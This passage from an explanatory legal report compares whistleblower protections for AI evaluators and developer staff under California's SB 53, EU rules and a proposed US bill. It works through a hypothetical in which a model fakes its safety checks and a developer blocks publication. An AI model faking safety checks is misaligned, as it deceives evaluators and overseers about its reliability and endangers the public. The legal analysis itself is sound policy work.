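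The directive also protects publication in some cases. A person who has reported to the authorities may go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. A person may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public. In both cases, there must be a breach of EU law or reasonable grounds to believe there is one. SB 53, by contrast, lets a covered employee report a catastrophic danger even if the developer has broken no law.

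The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the American gap. Grassley argued that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements deter people from coming forward, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report dangers to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer. Those who lost their jobs could get them back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). The bill was still in committee in the summer of 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

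| Law or rule | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Does it protect publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and certain colleagues | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees who report a breach of law | Government bodies, superiors and certain colleagues | No |
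| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and some individual contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | No |
| SEC rule | Anyone who reports a possible breach of securities law | The SEC | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and contractors' staff | Their organisation and the authorities | Yes, under the conditions above |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators of models on the market | Anyone, after the company's review | Yes, normally within 30 business days |
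| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Employees and independent contractors | Congress, the Justice Department and their employer | No |

The RAISE Act does not appear in the table because it has no whistleblower section of its own.

### When the developer refuses

Suppose the developer in the invented example plans to sell its model to electricity companies. The evaluator, which works in California, concludes that the faked safety checks could cause a blackout that kills many people. The evaluator's contract requires the developer's written approval to publish, and the developer refuses to give it.

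SB 53 does not require the developer to publish anything about the model before releasing it. If staff are already using the model, the developer may have to mention the danger in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, but that summary is secret. An evaluator that published anyway would break its contract, and SB 53 would give it no defence, so it would have to persuade a court that enforcing the contract was against public policy.

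The evaluator could report the danger to the state instead. The Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from members of the public, though it might decide that the finding did not meet the definition of an incident. OpenAI's contract allows disclosures that the law requires, but SB 53 permits evaluators to report without requiring them to. A developer with a similar contract could therefore claim that the report breached it.

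A 2016 federal statute also protects individual testers. It exempts anyone from trade-secret liability for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. This covers an evaluator's staff as well as a developer's, so it would protect a tester who handed over the training notes for that purpose. But the statute mentions only trade-secret claims, so the developer might still sue for breach of contract. It also may not cover a report that a model is dangerous, because a dangerous model does not necessarily break the law.

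The developer's own safety staff are in a stronger position. If they know of the finding, they can take it to the attorney general, and the law bars the developer from enforcing a contract against them for doing so. The evaluator could make sure they know by discussing its results with them before it sends a draft to the company's lawyers. But it cannot make them report the finding, and they may be afraid to.

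The evaluator's position improves if the developer releases the model, because the developer must then publish a summary of its risk assessments. If the summary claims that the model carries out safety checks reliably, the evaluator has good grounds to suspect a breach of SB 53 and can report it. If the summary does not mention safety checks, the evaluator would have to argue that the omission was misleading.

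If the developer also releases the model in the EU and has signed the code, the evaluator can repeat its test on the public version and send the company the result. The developer could then normally delay publication for about six weeks. An evaluator with staff in Europe might also rely on the directive, and might not have to wait if the danger was imminent. The directive probably would not protect people who did all their work in California under a contract with a Californian company.

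The European route probably would not work before release, because the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. The evaluator would therefore have the most freedom to publish only once electricity companies could already buy the model.
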